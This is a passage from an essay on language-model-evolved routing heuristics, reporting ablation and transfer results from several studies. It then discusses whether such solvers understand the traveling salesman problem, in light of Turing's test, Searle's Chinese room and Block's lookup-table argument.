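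They also replaced one part at a time to see where the improvement came from. On the TSP, the evolved removal operators alone cut the gap on the training instances from 1.85% to 0.49%. On the capacitated vehicle routing problem, in which vehicles with limited loads start from a depot and divide the customers among themselves, the evolved reinsertion operators helped most, cutting the gap from 4.6% to 1.5%. This makes sense because putting a customer back is harder when the vehicles nearby may be full.

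Combining better parts did not always produce a better solver. In one variant, Yu and colleagues gave the language model different roles, such as statistician or control engineer. On the TSP, the parts it wrote this way were better in 13 of 14 individual comparisons, but the solver assembled from them did worse on every group of instances and at every budget. Evidently, a part can depend on the others in ways that its own score doesn't measure.

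### One evolved heuristic, step by step

Hottung and colleagues published the logic of their best heuristic for capacitated vehicle routing in enough detail to follow. The TSP is the special case in which one vehicle can carry everything, so most of the logic would also make sense there. The evolved code chooses which customers to remove from their routes and the order in which to put them back.

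To remove customers:

1. Draw a target number, for example between 15 and 28.
2. With probability 20%, begin with a random stretch of one route. Otherwise begin with a single random customer.
3. Pick one of the customers chosen so far. With probability 60%, add one of its near neighbours on the map. With probability 25%, add a short stretch of its route. With probability 15%, add the customer just before or after it on the route.
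4. Repeat step 3 up to the target number, and fill up with random customers if necessary.

To order them:

1. Pick one of eight rules at random. Six of them sort by a score: distance from the depot, distance from the centre of the removed group, direction from the depot, demand, a mixture of demand and distance, or "connectivity". The seventh repeatedly goes to the nearest remaining customer, and the eighth shuffles.
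2. For a rule with a score, add a little random noise, then sort in ascending or descending order, again at random.

The removal steps usually take out customers who are near each other, often from several routes. A loop written by people then puts each customer back where it adds least to the length of the routes, and decides whether to keep the new solution. This lets customers change places within a route or move to another one. The order of reinsertion matters because more places are available to the customers who go back first.

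Connectivity is the least familiar of these rules. Each removed customer's score is the sum of 1/distance to every other removed customer. If P and Q are 1 km apart and R is 2 km from both, P and Q each score 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and R scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Hottung and colleagues say the rule is meant to put closely connected customers back first, but the code picks the sort direction at random, so on some calls those customers go back last.

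The search for this heuristic started from code that removed random customers and shuffled them. Each program ran for 20 seconds on each of 64 instances with 500 customers. Its score was the average distance plus a penalty of 0.0002 per line of code, so 100 lines added 0.02 to distances of about 37. Hottung and colleagues ran ten such searches of 40 rounds each and kept the best result.

Hottung and colleagues compared the evolved heuristic with SISRs, a leading hand-designed method that removes stretches of neighbouring routes. Given equal time, the evolved heuristic's solutions were 0.12% shorter on average with 500 customers, 0.19% shorter with 1,000 and 0.11% shorter with 2,000. For a standard benchmark of 100 varied instances, they evolved a separate heuristic on 128 similar instances, and it did better than SISRs on 71 of the 100 and worse on 26. These improvements on a very strong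 method are small, but statistical tests support them. On the instances with 500 to 2,000 customers, programs from EoH and ReEvo that build routes customer by customer gave solutions 20 to 27% longer than those of SISRs.

### What three experts found in the code

Three operations researchers, with 18, 15 and 8 years' experience of writing heuristics, read the best heuristic for each of three routing problems. All three co-wrote the paper, and Hottung and colleagues state that the exercise was not a scientific study.

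The experts found the code easy to read. One called it "surprisingly well-written", and all of them praised its division into functions and its helpful comments. However, they read a version that a language model had revised after the search. During the search, the model was prompted to leave out comments. The revision added explanations and simplified needlessly complicated uses of random numbers, and a test confirmed that performance had not changed. The experts' praise therefore shows that the heuristic can be written readably, but it is weaker evidence about the code as it evolved.

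They largely agreed about what was new. They knew of no published heuristic that exactly matched any of the three heuristics, but most of the components were familiar. The removal steps resemble SISRs, and sorting by demand or by distance from the depot is standard. They mainly saw novelty in how the code combined and weighted known ideas. The most experienced of them also picked out the connectivity score and, in the heuristic for deliveries with time windows, a rule that mixes five properties of a customer with random weights.

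Hottung and colleagues then removed components one at a time and ran each version ten times on 500 instances. On the capacitated problem, removing the component that adds near neighbours on the map had by far the largest effect, making the routes 2.8% longer. Removing the rule that sorts by distance from the depot made them 0.13% longer, about as much as the heuristic's whole advantage over SISRs at this size. Removing connectivity made them only 0.01% longer, but the difference was statistically significant. In the heuristic for time windows, removing the rule with five properties made no measurable difference.

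So the best-known idea contributed most, while the parts that looked new added little. The comparison may somewhat understate what the new parts contribute, because the ordering rules overlap and when one is removed, the others can make up for it. Removing several at once would be a better test.

One rule may have been harmful, since the capacitated heuristic did slightly better without the nearest-neighbour chain (p = 0.037). That is weak evidence when there are eight rules to test, but an evolved program can contain parts that don't help it, so it would be a mistake to assume that every line contributes to the result.

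The experts' criteria included whether people know why the code works well. The experts could follow what each function does and found the choices sensible, so they knew how the heuristic works. Hottung and colleagues admit that they could not fully explain how it reaches such good results. The removal tests partly explain this by showing which steps matter on these instances, but they don't show why it helps to add neighbours 60% of the time rather than, for example, 40%.

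### Carrying a heuristic over to another problem

If an evolved heuristic contains general knowledge of routing, some of it should still work when the problem changes. Yu and colleagues tested this by exchanging parts between their TSP solvers and their vehicle routing solvers. They exchanged only the four parts that control the search. These parts choose among the operators, update the record of how well each has worked, set how many cities to remove, and decide whether to accept a worse solution. Each solver kept its own operators for removing and reinserting cities.

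The test covered four pairs of solvers, one for each way of running the evolution. Controls from vehicle routing worked fairly well on the TSP. After 1,000 steps, the average gap rose from 0.82% to 0.95% in the default pair, fell from 0.91% to 0.79% in another, and grew by roughly half to two-thirds in the other two. The vehicle-routing controls were also faster, and with 60 seconds for each instance, two of the four solvers did better with them than with their own.

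The results were much worse in the other direction. With controls from the TSP, the vehicle routing gap after 1,000 steps rose from 1.05% to 2.3% in the default pair, and the relative increase ranged from 51% to 160% across the four pairs. The solvers still beat the hand-built version, which had a gap of 6.3%. However, they kept the evolved reinsertion operators, which account for most of the improvement on vehicle routing, so this result doesn't show that the imported controls were good. Judging the controls would require comparing them with hand-written ones around the same evolved operators.

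Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra constraints in vehicle routing. This is plausible, because evolution on vehicle routing tested the controls on both the order of stops and limited vehicle capacity, while evolution on the TSP involved no capacity limit. However, two problems are too few to establish a general rule.

Hottung and colleagues transferred code more loosely, by giving the language model their best heuristic for the capacitated problem and asking it to adapt the code to time windows, or to a version in which vehicles collect prizes and may skip customers. Searches that started this way did better on average than searches that started from scratch, but they had a head start because the original heuristic was the best result of ten full searches. Since the model rewrote the code for each new problem, the comparison also doesn't show how much of the heuristic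 would have worked unchanged.

A change in the instances can matter as much as a change of problem, but the operators that Hottung and colleagues evolved on instances with 500 customers still beat SISRs on instances with 2,000. It probably helps that the removal step takes out a similar number of customers whatever the size of the instance.

Zhu and colleagues found a less encouraging result in flow-shop scheduling, where jobs pass through a series of machines and the aim is to finish early. Stronger language models tended to write better heuristics for new instances of the kind used in training. On an older benchmark with different numbers of jobs and machines, the trend reversed in every framework. Zhu and colleagues suspect that stronger models exploit regularities of the training instances that don't hold elsewhere. But one or two models may be responsible for much of the reversal. With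 SimpleEvol, one Qwen model's heuristics had a gap of 1.1% on this benchmark, while those from most other models had about 0.3%.

### What the language model knew and what the search added

The language models in these experiments were almost certainly trained on textbooks and papers about routing, and quite possibly on the code of well-known solvers. Memory cannot explain a good rule that genetic programming builds from sums and distances, but it is the most obvious explanation when a language model writes code that resembles SISRs. Hottung and colleagues themselves think the literature probably inspired some of the components.

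The solvers of Yu and colleagues give a similar impression. Yu and colleagues describe several of the evolved design patterns as counterintuitive. In one, the solver measures how much worse a tour is as a percentage, so that the same rule suits small and large maps. In another, the number of cities to remove rises and falls during the run and is occasionally very large. Other parts give rarely used operators a bonus so that the solver keeps trying them. Several of these ideas have standard names in the literature, which Yu and colleagues use to describe the code. It may still have been a discovery that the ideas work well together here.

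Some of the knowledge came from the designers. The files that Hottung and colleagues gave the model included, for each customer, a list of the others sorted by distance. The heuristic's most valuable step, which adds near neighbours, can read them from this list. People also wrote the loop that puts each removed customer back where it lengthens the route least.

Hottung and colleagues ran the same search with six models, which is one way to examine what evolution adds. All six improved their operators substantially during the search, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss ended up ahead of the best hand-designed operators. A search with Gemini cost nearly $20 and one with gpt-oss less than $2, so price was a poor guide to performance. With the model held fixed, results were worse without mutation, and worst when ReEvo's evolutionary procedure replaced their own.

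Zhu and colleagues varied both the model and the framework. Averaged over the five frameworks, the gap on the TSP ranged from 8.6% for the best model to 16.1% for the worst. Averaged over the ten models, it ranged from 12.6% for the best framework to 14.5% for the worst. By this measure, the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5-mini accounts for much of that difference, but even without it the models differ more than the frameworks do.

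Zhu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that simple frameworks make better use of a more capable model. They plotted 1/gap against a model's scores on general benchmarks and found the steepest slope for SimpleEvol. However, the reciprocal magnifies differences between small gaps, so the result for GPT-5-mini strongly influences the slope. Without that model, SimpleEvol's average gap is 13.2% and FunSearch's is 13.3%. To check that the ranking was not due to one or two models, they left out each pair of models in turn, and SimpleEvol kept a steeper slope than each rival framework in at least 39 of the 45 cases. The advantage may well be real, but it is small with most of these models.

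None of this removes the search altogether, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* by comparing what a model produces on its own with what it reaches after 30 generations. They followed 15 models on eight tasks, in which the models wrote tours, prompts, equations and bin-packing heuristics. The candidates in the TSP tasks (30 and 60 cities) were tours, so only the bin-packing tasks concern evolved heuristics directly.

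Models that did well without evolution also tended to do well with it, but this explained only part of the differences in their final results. On the 60-city map, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Mistral-7B-Instruct began at a similar level, but Gemini's tours kept improving and became more alike, while Mistral kept producing very different tours without much gain. Across all the tasks, the frequency of small improvements predicted the final result and explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's unaided performance. Originality did not predict the final result.

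This last finding is less informative than it sounds, because a run's final result is the sum of its improvements, so a run that improves more often will usually end up higher. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where they paired models with similar unaided performance, one of which was better at improving the candidates it received. They then let the weaker improver produce a growing share of the new candidates. On the 60-city TSP and on bin packing, the final results fell steadily as that share rose. If only unaided performance mattered, replacing one model with the other should have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that revising a candidate in light of its score is a separate ability from producing a good one straight away.

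It is harder to say how much evolution contributes to the final quality. Zhang and colleagues took the best of 12 attempts as the unaided result, whereas an evolutionary run made 300, so some of the improvement could come from having more attempts. A fairer test would compare the run's result with the best of 300 independent candidates from the model. For heuristics, repeating the test on an invented routing problem with unusual rules would also help, because there would be fewer published solutions for the model to reproduce.

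## What do Turing's test and Searle's Chinese room imply for a program that finds good tours?

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by how well it answers questions. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a program could answer questions as well as any person and still understand nothing. Both wrote about machines that use language, so their views need some adapting before they apply to a program that only produces tours.

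### Replacing the question whether machines think

Turing opened with the question of whether machines can think, but considered it "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

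Turing never defined understanding. He discussed it most directly in his answer to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing pointed out that examiners already use a version of his game, with one candidate and no rival, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. He imagined an oral examination of a candidate whose sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. A winter's day would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. These are what-if questions about the poem, and Turing thought that if a machine could keep up such answers, Jefferson would stop dismissing it as a simple contrivance.

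Others have concluded from this paper that what a system can do settles whether it understands. This behavioural criterion goes further than Turing did. He treated success in the game as a good enough reason to speak of thinking, but he didn't treat failure as proof that a machine doesn't think. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and such a machine could easily lose the game.

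A tour solver would fail Turing's test at once because it cannot converse, but that failure is not evidence about how well it understands the TSP. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for being unable to shine in beauty competitions. Imitating a person would also be a strange goal for a solver. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away, and a solver would likewise have to return worse tours than it could find. A useful equivalent should therefore examine the solver without requiring it to imitate a person.

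### A three-step test for solvers

The nearest equivalent has three steps:

1. The examiner supplies instances of unfamiliar sizes and layouts, and the solver has to return good tours.
2. The examiner changes the rules, and the solver has to return good tours under the new ones.
3. The examiner asks questions about the problem, and the solver has to answer them correctly.

The table gives a judgement of how each of the four candidates for understanding would do.

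| Candidate | New sizes and layouts | New rules | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tour | Fails | Fails, except by luck | Fails |
| A heuristic | Often passes, sometimes with larger gaps | Passes if the new rule fits its usual input | Cannot answer in words |
| The search procedure | Passes by running again | Passes if someone supplies a suitable score and operators | Cannot answer in words |
| The search with its designer | Passes | Passes | The designer can answer |

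Even the best rules that Zhu and colleagues evolved for picking the next city had larger gaps from the optimal tour length on larger maps, so whether they pass a test on new sizes and layouts depends on how large a gap the examiner allows. In principle, a huge table of stored answers could also pass, which is one reason to ask whether understanding requires a method to be compact as well as successful.

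Some rule changes require no change to the program. If a road closes, the user can enter a very large distance for it, and a good heuristic that reads the table will avoid the road if possible. One-way streets are harder to handle because a 2-opt move reverses a stretch of the tour. The usual formula for the change in tour length omits that stretch, on the assumption that its length is the same in both directions, as it normally is. Suppose a move saves 3 km on the two edges it replaces, but the stretch between them is 5 km long in the old direction and 9 km in the new one. The tour becomes 1 km longer, while the program records a saving of 3 km. The program would keep accepting such moves because nothing in it checks the assumption. A person who knew why the formula works would see that it now needs another term.

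Other rules, such as that the bakery must come before the school, cannot be expressed in the program's input. It would be unfair to fail a solver for breaking a rule that it had no way to receive, so the examiner should provide a way to supply it. For a genetic algorithm, the natural way is through the scoring function. If the function adds 100 km to every tour that visits the school before the bakery, selection will favour tours that obey the rule, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. The search procedure is therefore more adaptable than most of the heuristics it could produce, because it contains so little about any particular problem. Earlier, this seemed a reason to doubt that it understands the TSP. Adapting it also requires somebody who understands the new rule to turn it into a score.

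A solver cannot take questions in words, but its user can answer some questions by running it. To find out how much a stop adds to the length of the tour, the user can run the program with and without that stop and subtract the second length from the first. The difference may even have the wrong sign. With straight-line distances, removing a stop never makes the shortest tour longer, because the driver can go directly from the stop before it to the stop after it. A heuristic can still return a longer tour for the smaller instance, because neither of its tours is guaranteed to be the shortest.

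An examiner can also question a program that cannot talk, by checking whether its choices agree with the right answer. One such question is whether adding 10 km to every road changes which tour is shortest. It does not, because every tour of n cities has n edges and so becomes 10n km longer. In the 2-opt comparison, both sides grow by 20 km, so the program accepts the same moves as before. But suppose an evolved rule divides the distance to each city by that city's average distance from the other unvisited ones, and picks the city with the lowest result. City X is 1 km away with an average of 3 km, and city Y is 4 km away with an average of 7 km. The rule picks X, because 1/3 is less than 4/7. With 10 km added to every road, the values become 11/13 (about 0.85) for X and 14/17 (about 0.82) for Y, so the rule switches to Y even though the ranking of the tours is unchanged.

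The 2-opt program passes this check, but it contains no statement of the reason, so an examiner who wants one has to ask the designer. Even people cannot always give one, since many can draw a good tour by eye without being able to say how. A language model that designed the program can answer in words, but it may have read the answers to the usual questions, so unfamiliar ones will be the most informative. Asking the model about its own understanding is less useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, ChatGPT replied in 2024 that it understood English words and then, when the questioner brought up Searle, that it lacked genuine comprehension.

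Turing would probably not have objected to counting a search and its designer together. He suggested building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and trying another if it learned badly. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that fixes it. Ordinary mutation in a genetic algorithm for tours doesn't trace causes in this way. A language model that receives a program along with its score comes closer to doing so. Turing also wanted to allow for machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work, so he wouldn't have disqualified an evolved heuristic because its workings were hard to explain.

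Under the behavioural criterion, 2-opt understands the problem if good tours on new maps are enough. If the solver must pass all three steps, only the search together with its designer qualifies. Turing's paper doesn't settle which version to use, although his oral examination suggests that he would have given the questions considerable weight.

### The Chinese room

Searle thought no amount of such testing could be enough. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say he didn't, although this isn't in the story, and the program could give answers of the same kind.

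In reply, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other symbols back. He does not know that the people outside call the symbols a story, questions and answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out formally. With one of its premises split in two, it goes like this:

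1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man in the room does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle held that brains are machines, and that a manufactured machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too. He denied only that running a certain program could be enough for understanding. In 1984, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he gave a more general reason: programs respond only to the form of symbols, whereas minds have thoughts with content, and manipulating forms is not by itself enough to produce content.

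Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, German rather badly and Chinese not at all. But he wrote that some things clearly have no understanding, including his car and his adding machine. People say that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle replied that "nothing is proved by such attributions", because people talk this way about tools that serve their purposes. On this view, a planner who says that the routing software "knows" the city is using a figure of speech.

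One can also define "understand" for a special purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schank as saying he meant that his program could build a linked chain of causes to represent the events of a story. Similarly, one could say that a solver understands an instance if it identifies the edges that good tours share. Such a definition is fine as long as nobody then assumes that the solver has everything else people have when they understand something.

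### A genetic algorithm carried out by hand

A clerk sits in a room with this table, a pile of lists and a page of instructions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **2** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

One of the lists is 1 3 2 4. Following the instructions, she looks up the entry for each pair of neighbours in the list, and for the last number with the first, and adds the entries to get 5 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 18. Another instruction is to swap the two middle numbers, which gives 1 2 3 4 and a total of 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14. Lists with lower totals get more tickets in a lottery for the next round, and she sometimes has to cut two lists and join the parts by a fixed rule. After some rounds she passes 1 2 3 4 under the door.

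Outside, a driver uses the list as a delivery route. The four stops are at the corners of a rectangle 3 km wide and 4 km long, and the clerk has removed a crossing from the route. The clerk doesn't know that there is a route, or that anything in the table could cross.

Turing had already explained what a digital computer is by describing such a worker, who follows a book of rules and has no authority to depart from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. That person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the paper are chess moves.

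Searle's argument applies easily to this genetic algorithm. If running it were enough for understanding the delivery problem, the clerk would understand the problem, but she has never heard of it. Her case also avoids some of the objections to the original. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Damper complained in 2001 that the room presupposes a program far beyond existing technology, and Daniel Dennett objected that anyone working through it by hand would be too slow to count as intelligent. The clerk's program exists, and she could finish a small instance in an afternoon, which is soon enough for the driver. Ned Block objected that Searle relies on an intuition about which things can think. We can find out whether the clerk knows about the deliveries without such an intuition, by asking her, but her answer doesn't settle whether anything else in the room understands.

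Searle distinguished features that are intrinsic to a system from those that exist only for an observer, which he later called observer-relative. The driver's belief that the bakery is near the school is about the bakery whether or not anyone interprets it, while the "2" on the clerk's sheet is about the bakery only because people outside use it that way. Suppose the same table gives the minutes it takes to clean a machine between four colours of paint. Everything in the room would be the same, including the lists the clerk writes and the one that wins, but her customer would read the winning list as a production schedule.

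### The systems, robot and other-minds replies

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Likewise, the clerk could memorise a small table and a page of instructions without understanding the deliveries any better.

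Several philosophers reject this step from the person to the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's argument that something inside a person's head may understand what the person does not, just as parts of the brain solve the equations that let us catch a ball. Others suggest that running the program could create a second mind, distinct from the man's. If someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would express beliefs and memories that the man doesn't have. This is a serious argument about a program that converses, but it has little bearing on the clerk, because a list of four numbers expresses no beliefs or memories and can be explained without a second mind.

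The systems reply is more convincing if it claims only that the whole system contains information about the instance that the clerk lacks. In a run with 50 cities, the pair 31–32 might spread to nearly every list in the pile without her noticing. Memorising the lists might not help, because she could know them by heart without seeing what they have in common. But Searle pointed out that a stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody wants to say that it understands anything. His comparison counts against the view that carrying information is enough for understanding, though the program, unlike a stomach, produces good tours.

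The robot reply to Searle is that a computer could understand if it had a body with which to sense and act on the world. The equivalent for tours would be a delivery van that measures travel times with sensors, enters them in the table, runs the genetic algorithm and drives the resulting tour. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot, where the camera's output would reach him as more meaningless symbols. A clerk inside the van would likewise receive numbers and send numbers out without learning that they had anything to do with roads. Searle added that people who give this reply have already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

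According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the middle may just be the wrong kind of connection between the symbols and the world. Fodor and others developed theories on which an internal state can be about something because of a causal connection between the two, without anyone interpreting the state. In the van, the table's entry for two stops rises when traffic between them slows, and the route may change as a result. On these theories, the table would be about roads and not paint.

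That would be a gain, but only in what the numbers refer to. A van that visited its stops in random order could have the same sensors, and its numbers would refer to the same roads. The robot reply therefore leaves open whether the program understands anything about ordering stops well.

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add and that people add by using them. He thought a state needs the right kind of history to have genuine content, and that natural selection or learning can provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this apparently leaves room for artificial systems that learn. Evolved heuristics have a somewhat similar history, since a step that considers near neighbours may survive because programs containing it produced shorter tours. If that counts, an evolved heuristic has a better claim to content than an identical program typed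 in by hand. That is hard to accept for anyone interested in what the programs can do, because the two would return the same tours on every map.

The other-minds reply is close to Turing's own position. It holds that we know only from people's behaviour that they understand things, so we should judge computers in the same way. Turing had warned that refusing to judge by behaviour leads to the view that one can be sure only of one's own thoughts, which he said people avoid by a polite convention that everyone thinks. Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they understand. He took the Chinese room to show that the behaviour can occur without understanding.

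The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a biological difficulty for this short reply. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, so it could not have favoured understanding if creatures without it could behave in exactly the same way as creatures with it. The point applies even more plainly to evolved heuristics, because the search usually selects programs on little more than tour length and perhaps running time. It can favour understanding only if understanding leads to shorter tours or faster programs.

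The other-minds reply, whatever its general merits, gives little reason to think that existing solvers understand the problem. A planner who has run a delivery office for years can rearrange the rounds when a bridge closes and say which customers make them expensive. A solver that only returns tours does not provide the same evidence of understanding, so we can treat the two differently without being prejudiced against machines.

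Searle also thought that people would stop attributing a mind to a robot once they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Turing had anticipated this reaction, remarking that people tend to find a machine's method "rather base" once someone describes it. Perhaps nobody can fully explain why an evolved heuristic works, but not knowing how a program works gives us no reason to think that it understands.

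### Does a mathematical problem have any meaning beyond its form?

The man in the Chinese room doesn't know that one of the symbols refers to hamburgers, and he can't find out by studying its shape. It is harder to say what the clerk lacks. She doesn't know about the bakery or the school, but mathematicians who study the TSP ignore such details and treat delivering bread and cleaning the paint machine as the same problem. The table contains everything that matters to the choice of tour, and a mathematician given it and asked for the list with the lowest total wouldn't need to ask what the numbers stood for.

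One can conclude that Searle's argument loses its force in mathematics, because there is nothing beyond the form to grasp. His remarks about simulation also seem less apt here. He wrote that a simulated fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, but a tour that a program computes is a real tour that a driver can follow. According to a principle of David Chalmers's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simulation of a thing is a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on how the parts of a system are organised. Finding a short tour probably meets this condition. Searle could accept this and still deny that the program understands what it is doing, since he allowed that his adding machine could calculate.

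Searle did apply his argument to arithmetic. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, he wrote, it will print "4", but it has no idea that "4" means 4. By this standard the clerk understands more than the computer, since she knows what numbers are. The comparison would be fairer if every numeral were replaced by an unfamiliar shape, and she had charts showing which shape to write when two others appear together and which of two shapes earns more lottery tickets. She could then carry out the whole algorithm without knowing that she was adding, or that one total was smaller than another.

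Without numerals, even "shorter" depends on how someone interprets the shapes. One person outside the room could read them as the original distances and say that the clerk is looking for the shortest tour. Another could read each entry as the profit on a trip, equal to 10 minus the original number, so that the shapes for 3, 4 and 5 stand for profits of 7, 6 and 5. The winning list then has a profit of 7 + 6 + 7 + 6 = 26 and the crossed one has 22, so on this reading the clerk is looking for the most profitable tour. Both readings fit everything she does, and nothing in the room makes either one the correct reading.

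On both readings, however, a list must contain every item once and return to its start, its value is a sum over neighbouring pairs, and the same list is best. A mathematician would say that this shared structure is the problem itself, and that calling the best value the lowest or the highest makes no difference. The structure does not seem to come from the reader, even though the names "distance" and "shorter" do.

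In the 1990s Searle denied even this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that computation is observer-relative, because one can find a pattern in the moving molecules of a wall that matches the structure of a word processor. Chalmers, Block and others answered that a computer's steps would have been different if its input had been different, and that the wall has no such regularity. The clerk's table illustrates their point. If someone changes the entry for 1 and 2 from 3 to 9, the list 1 2 3 4 totals 20. The old crossed list still totals 18 and is now the best, and the clerk's procedure can find it. Reinterpreting the wall would not make its molecules respond to the change. This seems a good answer to Searle, since the clerk's results depend on her table in the same way whoever interprets them.

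So not knowing about the deliveries doesn't stop the clerk from understanding the TSP, even though only other people know what her symbols stand for in everyday life. But manipulating the form of a purely formal problem doesn't guarantee understanding it. Suppose somebody gives the clerk her numerals back and tells her that she is looking for the list with the lowest total. She now knows what the problem is, but she can follow her instructions perfectly for years without learning that good lists tend to share pairs, or that removing a crossing always shortens a tour of points on a map. Searle's argument therefore keeps some of its force in mathematics, because a person can carry out a method without seeing why it works.

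By Searle's standard, LKH understands no more about the TSP than a program that returns random tours, and passing all three steps of the test would not change that. The standard may be right for minds, but it doesn't help anyone decide which heuristic to trust on a new map.

Searle wrote that whatever meaning a program appears to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it. This fits 2-opt, because a programmer who writes it knows that the numbers are distances and can explain why each move shortens the tour. People also decide what the numbers mean in an evolved heuristic, but they didn't choose all of its rules. Hottung and colleagues could follow every function in their best heuristic but could not fully explain its results. If Searle is right that the program understands nothing, nobody yet fully understands why that heuristic works so well.

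## Does a compact and efficient method amount to understanding?

A table that listed the shortest tour for every possible map would return perfect tours, yet few people would say it understands the TSP. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used a table of this kind to argue against the behavioural criterion. One response is that the problem with the table is its size, and that a short, fast program giving the same answers would have to contain something the table lacks.

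### A table that holds every answer

Block thought that intelligence depends on the internal processing behind a system's responses as well as on the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He called this doctrine psychologism. If it is right, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation although only one was intelligent. The processing need not resemble ours, however. Block imagined Martians whose minds work on different engineering principles but who trade with us and contribute to our journals, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

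McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes Block's machine. Its programmers list every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party seems to be an ordinary, sensible person. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one, and prints its next line. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows is that of its programmers. McDermott notes that the method needs a fixed time limit, because otherwise the table could not cover every conversation.

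A table of tours needs similar limits. Suppose that every map has exactly 10 cities, at different points of a 100 × 100 grid, with straight-line distances. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 of the 10,000 points, and each choice is an instance. Ten cities have 181,440 tours, so recording the shortest takes 18 bits, and the whole table needs about 5 × 10³⁴ bits. A machine that filled in a billion entries a second would take almost 10¹⁷ years to complete it.

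The finished table never adds or compares distances, and it has no entry for a map with 11 cities or with a city between two grid points. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The same could be said of the tour table, since testing it on a single map with 11 cities would reveal its limits. But Block's defenders can restrict the comparison to maps the table covers, where it gives the same answers as a perfect solver and differs only in method.

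### The reply from complexity

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) applies similar arithmetic to conversation. He generously assumes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table of every possible exchange up to that length would be finite, but far too large to fit in the observable universe.

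He lists Block, Ian Parberry, Hector Levesque and Stuart Shieber among the writers who had already considered the resources needed to pass Turing's test, mostly in discussions of Searle's Chinese room. Many of Searle's critics say that his story encourages people to imagine that the room contains something as simple as a giant table. They agree that the table would understand nothing, but they consider this irrelevant because no such table could exist. To explain how a program could pass the test while fitting in a real computer and answering promptly, they say, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

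Šekrst and Skansi's *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) summarises Parberry's version of the reply as the claim that computation takes resources in every possible world. The table in the room grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so the man could not search it fast enough to pass for a Chinese speaker. Šekrst and Skansi add that a huge table computes answers without solving anything, because all the real work went into filling it. They give the example of a child who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 and uses this to multiply 771 by 81. A child who had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers would only have to recall the answer.

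The child's multiplication table shows that storing answers is not a fault in itself. Good solvers do it too. LKH, for example, works out a short list of promising edges for each city and then uses it repeatedly. The giant table is suspicious because it contains only stored answers.

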